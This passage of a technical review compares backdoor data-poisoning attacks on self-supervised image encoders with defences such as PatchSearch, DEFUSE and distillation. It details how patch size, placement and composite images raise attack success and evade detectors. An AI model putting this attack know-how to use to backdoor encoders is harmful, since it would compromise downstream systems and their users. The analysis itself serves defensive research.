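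SSL-Backdoor's failure on ImageNet-100 does not contradict the earlier results, because the test did not repeat the original attack. Dai and colleagues kept the patch size fixed, and they note that the patch becomes proportionally tiny on the larger images. For example, an 8-by-8-pixel patch covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.1% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. The patch in the original experiments covered 5% of the image.

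Their encoders were also less accurate. On clean ImageNet-100 data, MoCo v2 reached 37% and BYOL 55%, compared with 50% and 66% in Tejankar and colleagues' experiments. But weak features are unlikely to be the main problem, because Tejankar and colleagues' BYOL encoder was only 53% accurate after 60 epochs, and the attack on Rottweiler was already at full strength by then.

The category share partly supports Dai and colleagues' view that clean trucks in the pretraining data made CorruptEncoder fail. Those trucks outnumbered the composites by about ten to one, compared with two to one when Zhang and colleagues attacked the Greater Swiss Mountain dog. But Noisy Alignment succeeded at ten to one, so the share cannot fully explain the failure.

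### Larger datasets

Saha and colleagues motivate their attack with SEER, an encoder trained on a billion public Instagram pictures, too many to inspect by hand. The largest pretraining set in these four papers is much smaller: ImageNet-1k, with 1.3 million images. The largest encoder they name is ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer.

At SEER's scale, 0.5% would be five million poisoned pictures, which is hardly realistic for one attacker. The usual 650 pictures would be less than one in a million. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred might still be enough, because a larger dataset has more pictures of each category and so has room for many poisoned images even at a low rate. This means an attacker could place many images, but whether a few hundred would work depends on whether the number matters more than the rate. Their own ImageNet-1k test is discouraging, since poisoning all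 of the roughly 1,300 pictures in the category gave an ASR of 2%.

An attacker might do better by choosing a rare target. Even in a very large dataset, a few hundred poisoned images could make up most of the pictures of an uncommon dog breed, much as the composites did for the targets from ImageNet100-B. But those composites made up 0.5% of the pretraining set, so the high ASRs do not show that the attack would work if they were mixed with a billion other images. A training run with only a few passes over the data would also use each poisoned image only a few times, instead of 200.

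A direct test would keep the poisoned images fixed and add increasing numbers of unrelated clean ones. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they pretrained on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and found that CorruptEncoder had a high attack success rate at every size. They don't say whether they kept 650 composites or raised the number to hold the poisoning rate at 0.5%. If the number stayed at 650, the result suggests that composites still work when somewhat diluted. If it grew with the dataset, the result doesn't show whether a few hundred images could poison a much larger one.

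## How patch size, appearance and placement change the result

The attacker also chooses the patch's size, appearance and placement. Saha and colleagues made each patch by enlarging a 4-by-4 grid of random colours to 50 by 50 pixels and smoothing it, which covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. Zhang and colleagues used a 40-by-40-pixel square in which every pixel had a random value. They used the same patch when they re-ran SSL-Backdoor, so their unfavourable result for pasting comes from a smaller patch with a different pattern than the original.

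### "Random" positions close to the middle

Saha and colleagues pasted their patches at random positions on both the training and test images. Tejankar and colleagues, who followed the same set-up, add that the position always left a 25% margin on every side. If the whole patch stays out of the margins, its centre is at most about 31 pixels from the centre of the image, horizontally or vertically.

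The margin helps the attack because more crops contain the whole patch. If crops are again square and cover between 8% and 100% of the picture, about three quarters contain the whole patch with the margin, compared with about 45% when the patch can be anywhere. An attacker can choose to leave a margin, so this doesn't make the experiments unrealistic, but the published success rates may not hold for patches near the edge of a picture.

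### Larger patches and repeated patches

Saha and colleagues did not vary the patch size. Tejankar and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of size for pasted patches when they tried two larger patches while checking their defence. They used BYOL with Rottweiler as the only target and poisoned 0.5% of the training set.

| Patch side | Share of picture | Position | Accuracy on patched images, clean / poisoned encoder | FP | ASR |
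|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5% | with 25% margin | 60.6% / 39.9% | 1,927 | 39% |
| 75 pixels | 11% | anywhere | 55.0% / 36.4% | 1,588 | 32% |
| 100 pixels | 20% | anywhere | 45.6% / 20.4% | 2,482 | 50% |

These three runs show no clear trend. The differences are no larger than the swings in the count for the 50-pixel patch late in pretraining.

The position changed along with the size, so their effects are harder to separate. Under the same assumptions about crops, 40% of crops contain the whole 75-pixel patch and 35% contain the whole 100-pixel patch, about half as many as for the 50-pixel patch with its margin. The attack still worked about as well. Either a larger patch is easier to learn, or the encoder can learn from a view that shows only part of it.

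A 100-pixel patch also hides much of the picture. Adding it to the test images lowered the clean encoder's accuracy from 65.7% to 45.6%. The clean encoder produced only 15 false positives for Rottweiler, so hiding the subject is not enough to cause the targeted misclassification. But it might make the attack easier once the encoder has learned the patch, since less of the original content remains to influence the classification.

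On tiny images, the patch can make a model misclassify images as the target category even without poisoning. For CIFAR-10, Tejankar and colleagues used an 8-by-8 patch, which cut a clean encoder's accuracy from 79% to 54% and gave an attack success rate of 7%. The 62% success rate they report for the poisoned encoder therefore slightly overstates the effect of the poisoning.

With MoCo v3 on a vision transformer, pasting five copies of the patch on each poisoned picture instead of one raised the average number of false positives from 1,709 to 1,997, and the attack success rate (ASR) from 34.5% to 40.3%. The five copies covered about a quarter of each picture. The test images apparently still carried one patch, because the clean encoder's results are identical in the two experiments.

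Doubling the number of poisoned pictures in the same set-up had a larger effect, producing 2,536 false positives. Extra copies on the same pictures seem to be a poor substitute for extra pictures. However, the middle half of a 224-pixel picture has room for only four separate 50-pixel squares, so at least one copy must have been outside it or overlapped another.

### How small can the patch be?

Zhang and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder's ASR is high once the patch is more than about 20 pixels wide. A 20-pixel patch covers 0.8% of a 224-pixel test image. Its share of a composite varies because each composite's size depends on the size of the cut-out object.

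Dai and colleagues attribute SSL-Backdoor's failure on ImageNet-100 to their fixed patch size, and their measurements fit this explanation. They measured the average cosine similarity between the features of different images, with and without the patch. Adding the patch raised it by 0.05 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10, depending on the pretraining method, but by less than 0.01 on ImageNet-100. The ImageNet-100 encoders therefore seem to have barely learned to detect the patch, so they could hardly associate it with the target category. Dai and colleagues suggest scaling the patch to the image. Repeating their experiment with a patch that covers 5% of the image would test their explanation.

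The 20-pixel threshold doesn't apply to every kind of training. Zhang and colleagues reached an attack success rate of 97.7% for street sign with a 16-by-16 patch on CLIP, which learns from captions. The caption named the target category, so the encoder did not have to learn the association by matching two crops.

### Why the crop calculation favours small patches

Larger patches are easier to recognise, but fewer crops contain them whole. In the earlier example of a 200-by-100 composite with a 20-pixel patch and 60-pixel crops, there is a 4/49 chance that the first crop lies inside the object and the second contains the whole patch but none of the object.

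Enlarging the centred patch to 40 pixels cuts that chance to 1/49. The crop with the patch can start at only 20 pixels of the 140-pixel horizontal range, down from 40. The crop's vertical position also begins to matter, because only half of the possible positions cover all of the patch's rows.

The next table averages over crop sizes, as Zhang and colleagues do in their theory, and counts both orders of the two crops. The figures for different patch sizes are a new calculation, not results from their paper. The last column is the relevant one if the encoder learns the patch from pairs in which both views show it.

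| Patch side (object is 100 pixels wide) | One crop inside the object, the other with the patch and no object | Both crops contain the whole patch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 20 pixels | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 30 pixels | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 40 pixels | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 50 pixels | 1.3% | 1.4% |

Both columns fall at nearly the same rate, so a size test can't distinguish the two accounts. CorruptEncoder needs a patch of roughly 20 pixels to work well, so the geometry alone, which favors the smallest possible patch, is clearly not enough to choose a size. Above 20 pixels the measured ASR stays high, even though going from 20 to 40 pixels halves the number of useful pairs in the example. The attack may have more useful pairs than it needs, or a crop that shows most of the patch may work nearly as well as one that shows all of it.

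### Moving the patch within the composite

Moving the patch away from the centre also lowers the chance. In the example, moving the 20-pixel patch 30 pixels left, right, up or down cuts the chance from 4/49 to 1/49, as does doubling its width. The chance also averages 1/49 if the attacker puts the patch at a random spot in the right half.

Zhang and colleagues reduced, but did not eliminate, this kind of loss by placing the patch at a random point within what they call the central 0.25 fraction of the free area. If this means the patch stays within the middle half in each direction, the chance in the example drops from 8% to about 5%.

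In a direct test of placement, the object stayed in its recommended position while the patch went anywhere in the composite, anywhere in the free area, or exactly in the centre of the free area. The central position gave the highest attack success rate (ASR), and a similar result was reported for the position of the object.

Like the test of background width, this result supports their layout but not their explanation, because a central patch is also more likely to appear whole in both views. Placing the patch anywhere in the composite has another disadvantage. The patch can land on the object, and then any crop that contains the whole patch also contains part of the object.

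### Colour and pattern

Zhang and colleagues compared a white, a purple and a multicoloured patch. The multicoloured patch had the highest attack success rate, which they attributed to its rarity in the pretraining data. This is plausible, since the contrastive loss rewards features that few other images share. But rarity is probably not the whole explanation, because plain purple squares, unlike white areas, are also uncommon in photographs.

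Recolouring may matter as well. Training changes the colours of each view at random, so a purple square may turn blue or grey, leaving only its outline to distinguish it. A multicoloured pattern keeps its arrangement of light and dark areas. Comparing three patches can't separate these explanations. One way to do so would be to test several multicoloured patterns that are equally rare but differ in how well they survive recolouring.

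Even patches made in the same way can differ in effect, as the untargeted attack showed. All ten patches that Saha and colleagues used did about the same harm to a clean MoCo v2 encoder, whose accuracy on patched images stayed between 46.4% and 47.7%, so hiding more of the picture does not explain the differences. The poisoned encoders must have learned to respond more strongly to some patches than to others, although each result comes from a single run.

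The results of the targeted attacks may therefore depend on the patches as well as the categories, but neither Saha and colleagues nor Tejankar and colleagues swapped patches between categories. For MoCo v2, ambulance is a hard target and tabby cat is an easy one. Swapping their patches would show how much of the difference between the targets is due to the patches.

The trigger doesn't have to be a compact square. In one variant of CorruptEncoder, Zhang and colleagues blended a large, faint pattern into the area beside the object. The attack still worked, with an ASR of 71.7%, compared with 89.9% for the usual patch.

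### Placement in training and at test time

The patch's position in a poisoned training image affects what the encoder learns. Its position in a test image affects whether the encoder recognises the patch and how much of the subject the patch hides. The experiments mostly do not separate these effects.

Saha and colleagues placed the patch at random positions in both training and test images. Zhang and colleagues put it near the centre of the free area in training images but do not say where they put it on test images. Their placement test compared only training positions. Neither group tested a single poisoned encoder with the patch at different positions on the test images, which would take little compute because it needs no new pretraining.

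The patch's exact position at test time probably matters little for a ResNet-18. Random crops shift the patch during training, so even a patch that is always in the centre of its half appears in many parts of a view. The network also averages its features over the whole image. A vision transformer receives information about position, so it might be more sensitive. With either network, a patch in a corner leaves more of the subject visible, which should make the attack harder if the rest of the image competes with the patch.

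Differences in size could matter more than differences in position. Training enlarges each crop to the network's input size, and the patch grows with it. On a 224-pixel picture, a crop that covers 8% of the area is about 63 pixels wide, so a 50-pixel patch inside it becomes about 177 pixels wide. A crop of the whole picture leaves the patch at 50 pixels, the smallest size at which the whole patch appears in training. The patch is also 50 pixels wide at test time.

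Saha and colleagues warn that someone could show the patch to a self-driving car's camera, but in their experiments they paste it digitally at a fixed size. A printed patch seen from a distance could easily appear smaller than 50 pixels. Testing an encoder poisoned with 50-pixel patches on images with patches of several sizes would show how quickly the attack weakens, but neither Saha nor Tejankar and their colleagues report such a test.

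## Whether poisoned images can be found or their effect removed

Many defences for labelled data look for a class whose images split into two groups in feature space, because the smaller group may be the poisoned images. An unlabelled pretraining set has no classes to inspect. Tejankar and colleagues designed PatchSearch for such sets, and it needs no labels, trusted clean images, or knowledge of the patch or the target category.

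### How PatchSearch works

The defender first pretrains an encoder on the suspect data and lets the attack succeed. The defender then uses the encoder's response to the patch to help find the images that contain it.

1. The defender computes features for all training images and sorts them into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which puts each image with the nearest of 1,000 cluster centres. Poisoned images should end up together because the encoder reacts strongly to the patch.
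2. For a given image, Grad-CAM finds the 60-by-60-pixel window that does most to place the image in its cluster. Grad-CAM normally needs a trained classifier, so PatchSearch uses the cluster centres as a substitute.
3. The defender pastes this window on 1,000 other images and counts how many of them move to the first image's cluster. This count is the image's poison score. The 1,000 test images all lie close to their own cluster centres, so an ordinary piece of fur or grass should move few of them.
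4. Scoring every image would be wasteful, so the defender scores two random images per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. This takes about 8,000 scores, or 6% of the training set.
5. The defender pastes the windows from the 20 highest-scoring images onto random training images and trains a small network to tell the pasted images from unaltered ones. Every training image that this network classifies as patched is removed, and the defender pretrains a new encoder on the rest.

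The fifth step is needed because the scores alone are not reliable enough. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every training image, ranking them by score gave poor precision in some runs. The small network's training set is also noisy, since some of the "unaltered" images are real poisons. To limit the effect of this noise, they leave out the highest-scoring tenth of the images and stop training early.

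### Results on pasted patches

In the table, recall is the share of poisoned images that PatchSearch removed, and precision is the share of removed images that were poisoned. The results are for the SSL-Backdoor attack on ImageNet-100, averaged over the ten original pairs of category and patch.

| Encoder | Poisoning rate | Recall | Precision | Images removed | ASR before / after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
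| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 98.0% | 58.8% | 1,115 | 42.0% / 0.7% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 | 34.5% / 0.8% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 | 51.2% / 1.5% |

A clean encoder has an ASR of about 0.5% in these tests, so retraining removed nearly all of the effect. PatchSearch's modest precision does little harm, because it discarded at most about 1,100 clean images out of roughly 127,000. For ViT-B at the lower poisoning rate, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. Adding i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the views, raised accuracy to 75.2% and cut the false positives from 40 to 19.

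PatchSearch works less well when the attack is weak. With MoCo v2 on a ResNet-18, where the ASR was 14.2%, only about half of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned. Tejankar and colleagues instead searched with the ViT-B encoder and then trained MoCo v2 on the filtered data, which lowered the ASR to 0.8%. A defender should therefore search with an encoder that is easy to backdoor, even if they plan to use a different one afterward. The search took about an hour and a half on four GPUs, compared with about 16 hours of pretraining, so most of the extra time goes to pretraining the search encoder. That pretraining can probably stop early, since the attack on BYOL was often at full strength well before the last epoch.

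The defence also worked against variants of the attack. It found 99.7% of the poisoned pictures from Food-101. When each poisoned picture carried five copies of the patch, it cut the false positives from 1,997 to 42. On CIFAR-10, the small network wasn't necessary. Removing the most suspicious tenth of the clusters removed every poisoned image, and the ASR fell from 62% to 8%, about the same as for a clean encoder.

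### Choosing the window without knowing the patch

The defender doesn't know how large the patch is, and a badly chosen window makes PatchSearch much less accurate. If the window is the wrong size, most images get similar poison scores. If it is about right, a few images score far higher than the rest. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest relative standard deviation,

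$$\mathrm{RSD}(w) = \frac{\sigma_w}{\mu_w}$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the poison scores for a window with side $w$. Dividing by the mean is necessary because larger windows tend to change the scale of all the scores. A 200-pixel window, for instance, covers about 80% of a 224-pixel image and would presumably move many images to a new cluster whatever it showed. They tried sizes from 10 to 200 pixels against the 50-pixel patch. In every setting, the size with the highest RSD was also the one that found the most poisons among the top 20.

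A defender also doesn't know whether the data contain any poison. On clean data, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set, and Tejankar and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Accuracy on images with a patch, for example, fell from 64.6% to 63.2%. PatchSearch removed several times as many clean images as it did from the poisoned sets, probably because the small network had no trigger to learn and learned some common detail instead. The number of removed images is therefore not evidence of an attack. Looking at the 20 highest-scoring images is more informative, because most of them show the same coloured square in a poisoned set.

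### Composites are harder to find

PatchSearch does much worse against poisoned images in which the object and the patch are apart. Zhang and colleagues found that it caught 83.7% of SSL-Backdoor's poisoned images but only 37.1% of CorruptEncoder's. A weak attack can't explain the lower detection rate this time, since CorruptEncoder had an ASR of 89.9% in this test and SSL-Backdoor only 14.3%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the unrelated backgrounds, which give the patched areas more varied features. This is plausible, because pictures of Rottweilers would be close together in feature space even without the patch, while composites with kitchens, lakes and streets may scatter over many clusters. Another possible reason is that Grad-CAM picks out the cut-out dog instead of the patch, so the defender pastes a piece of dog on the test images. If either explanation is right,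 clustering crops of the training images instead of whole images might help, because some crops would show the patch without the dog.

At 37.1% recall, about 410 of the 650 composites would stay in the training set. Zhang and colleagues measured only detection here, but Chen and colleagues also retrained after using PatchSearch against Noisy Alignment. That attack joins a reference image to an unrelated patched picture.

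| Pretraining method | Images removed | Recall | Precision | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 38,710 | 46.3% | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| SimSiam | 28,666 | 49.1% | 1.2% | 77.1% |

In their main comparison, the undefended ASRs were 84.8% and 97.1%, so the ASR fell by about 20 points with each method. The recall overstates how well PatchSearch finds poisons, because with MoCo v2 it removed about 30% of the training set, and removing 30% at random would have caught 30% of the poisons. Because it also removed so many clean images, the poisoning rate only dropped from 0.5% to about 0.4%. Noisy Alignment still has an ASR above 50% at a poisoning rate of 0.2%.

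PatchSearch removed 30% of the data, compared with the 5% that Tejankar and colleagues saw on a clean set, so something probably went wrong early in the search. A different window or search encoder might have done better, and researchers who propose an attack have little reason to tune a defence against it. But two groups using different composites both found that PatchSearch misses more than half of them, so its 98% recall on pasted pictures doesn't carry over to composites. PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a small local patch, which limits it against other kinds of trigger.

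### Checking the encoder or the test images

Other detectors examine the trained encoder or test images instead of the training data. DECREE searches for a small pattern that, when added to many different images, makes the encoder give them nearly the same features. DeDe tries to rebuild each test image from its features and flags the image if the reconstruction is poor. Beatrix compares the correlations among a test image's features with those of known clean images.

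Chen and colleagues tested these detectors on SSL-Backdoor, Noisy Alignment and BadEncoder, in which the attacker trains the encoder. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen backdoored case higher than a clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Dataset | BadEncoder | SSL-Backdoor | Noisy Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
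| DeDe | CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Beatrix | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| DECREE | ImageNet-100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DeDe | ImageNet-100 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, all three detectors detected Noisy Alignment more easily than SSL-Backdoor, the reverse of the pattern with PatchSearch. Composites are harder to find in the training data, but a backdoor that pulls patched images more tightly together may be easier to detect in the trained encoder.

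On ImageNet-100, both detectors performed close to guessing or worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that detection is harder in high-dimensional spaces. DECREE failed there on BadEncoder even though BadEncoder's ASR was above 94%, which suggests that the problem lies more with the detectors than with the poisons. A fourth detector, SCAn, looks for classes whose features form two groups. On ImageNet-100 with SimSiam, it flagged 3.7% of Noisy Alignment's poisoned cases and 4.9% of the clean ones.

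All six researchers who developed Noisy Alignment later worked on a detector, *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that earlier defences assume too much, such as that the trigger is a visible coloured patch or that the defender has clean data from the same source as the training set. It also points out that one detector for encoders trained with captions relies on how densely features are packed around a poisoned image, a signal absent in encoders trained only on images.

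Their method rebuilds images from features, as DeDe does, but compares each rebuilt image with the original by meaning instead of by pixels. They fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to accept the suspect encoder's features in place of a text prompt. If the encoder maps a patched picture of a laptop to the features of a Rottweiler, the diffusion model should generate a picture of a Rottweiler. The defender then uses a second, trusted encoder, such as DINOv2, to compare the generated picture with the original, and treats the original as suspicious if the similarity is low. Comparing pixels would not work well, because an encoder's features keep too little detail to restore the exact layout, and two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel.

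The DEFUSE paper claims that its method substantially outperforms earlier detectors against both data poisoning and attackers who control training. The method suits patch attacks because a successful attack must give an image features that don't match its content. It is less suited to cleaning a training set, because a poisoned picture of a Rottweiler with a patch shows a Rottweiler and has the features of one, so the drawing would match. The defender also needs a trusted encoder, and could often use that instead of the suspect one.

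*BackdoorIDS* (2026) proposes a test that needs no second encoder. The test disturbs an image step by step and tracks its features. If the image carries a trigger, the encoder attends mostly to the trigger until the disturbance destroys it. Attention then returns to the rest of the image, and the features jump. The features of a triggered image therefore form more than one cluster, while those of a clean image form just one. The test presumably works best against attacks in which the patch dominates the image. *TrojanDec* (2025) is another detector for triggered inputs.

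### Distilling the encoder on clean images

A defender can also try to remove the backdoor without finding any poisoned images. Saha and colleagues did this with CompRess, a method for training a new encoder (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher). The student sees only clean, unlabeled images. For each image $x$, CompRess compares the teacher's features $t(x)$ and the student's features $s(x)$ with the teacher's features of a set of anchor images $a_1, a_2, \dots$, and turns the similarities into probabilities:

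$$p_j(x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(t(x), t(a_j))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(t(x), t(a_k))/\tau)}, \qquad q_j(x) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s(x), t(a_j))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(s(x), t(a_k))/\tau)}$$

Training makes $q$ as close as possible to $p$, so the student learns which anchors each image resembles. The teacher would place a patched image of a laptop near the same anchors as a Rottweiler, but the student's training data contains no patched laptops, so the student has no example of this to copy.

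Saha and colleagues tested distillation on MoCo v2 encoders from the stronger attack, with a poisoning rate of 1%. Distillation on a clean quarter of ImageNet-100 cut the average number of false positives from 1,683 to 38, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to their own attacks, with African hunting dog as the target.

| Attack on MoCo v2 | Clean images, as a share of the pretraining set | ASR before / after | Accuracy before / after |
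|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 25% | 34.0% / 0.8% | 50.1% / 44.6% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 10% | 34.0% / 0.9% | 50.1% / 38.3% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 5% | 34.0% / 1.1% | 50.1% / 32.1% |
| CorruptEncoder | 20% | 89.9% / 1.0% | 61.2% / 58.7% |
| CorruptEncoder | 5% | 89.9% / 1.1% | 61.2% / 49.4% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 20% | 97.8% / 1.1% | 61.7% / 58.6% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | 5% | 97.8% / 0.9% | 61.7% / 49.9% |

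The ASR falls to about 1% in every row, and Chen and colleagues report less than 1% for Noisy Alignment, also with a large loss of accuracy. Of the defences tested on all three attacks, only distillation worked each time. That makes sense, because distillation doesn't depend on how the attacker built the poisoned images.

Against pasted patches, though, PatchSearch is the better choice. In the same setting as the first row, it needed no trusted images and left 50 false positives and an accuracy of 49.4%. Distillation needs about 32,000 images known to be clean to get within six points of the original accuracy. The defender can't use a random sample of the suspect data instead, since even a 5% sample would contain about 30 poisoned images at the usual rate, and it's unclear how many the student can tolerate. The loss of accuracy probably depends more on the number of clean images than on their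 share, in which case someone with a large trusted collection would lose less than the table suggests.

### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

Someone who builds a classifier on a suspect encoder already has some clean labelled images and can use them to fine-tune the whole network instead of training only a linear probe. For Tejankar and colleagues' MoCo v3 encoders, fine-tuning with 1% of the labels cut the ASR from 34.5% to 13.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images rose from 70.6% to 72.2%. The attack still misdirected about one in seven patched images, but fine-tuning needs neither the pretraining data nor a second pretraining run.

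More labels might help. Fine-tuning the masked autoencoder on 10% of the labels instead of 1% reduced false positives from 98 to 40. Tejankar and colleagues note that a very high learning rate would also erase the backdoor, but the network would lose much of what it learned in pretraining and overfit the labelled images. Fine-tuning also produces a separate network for every task, which removes one of the main reasons to use a general-purpose encoder. But it combines well with the other defences. After PatchSearch and i-CutMix, the fine-tuned encoder gave 17 false positives and reached 78.1% accuracy.
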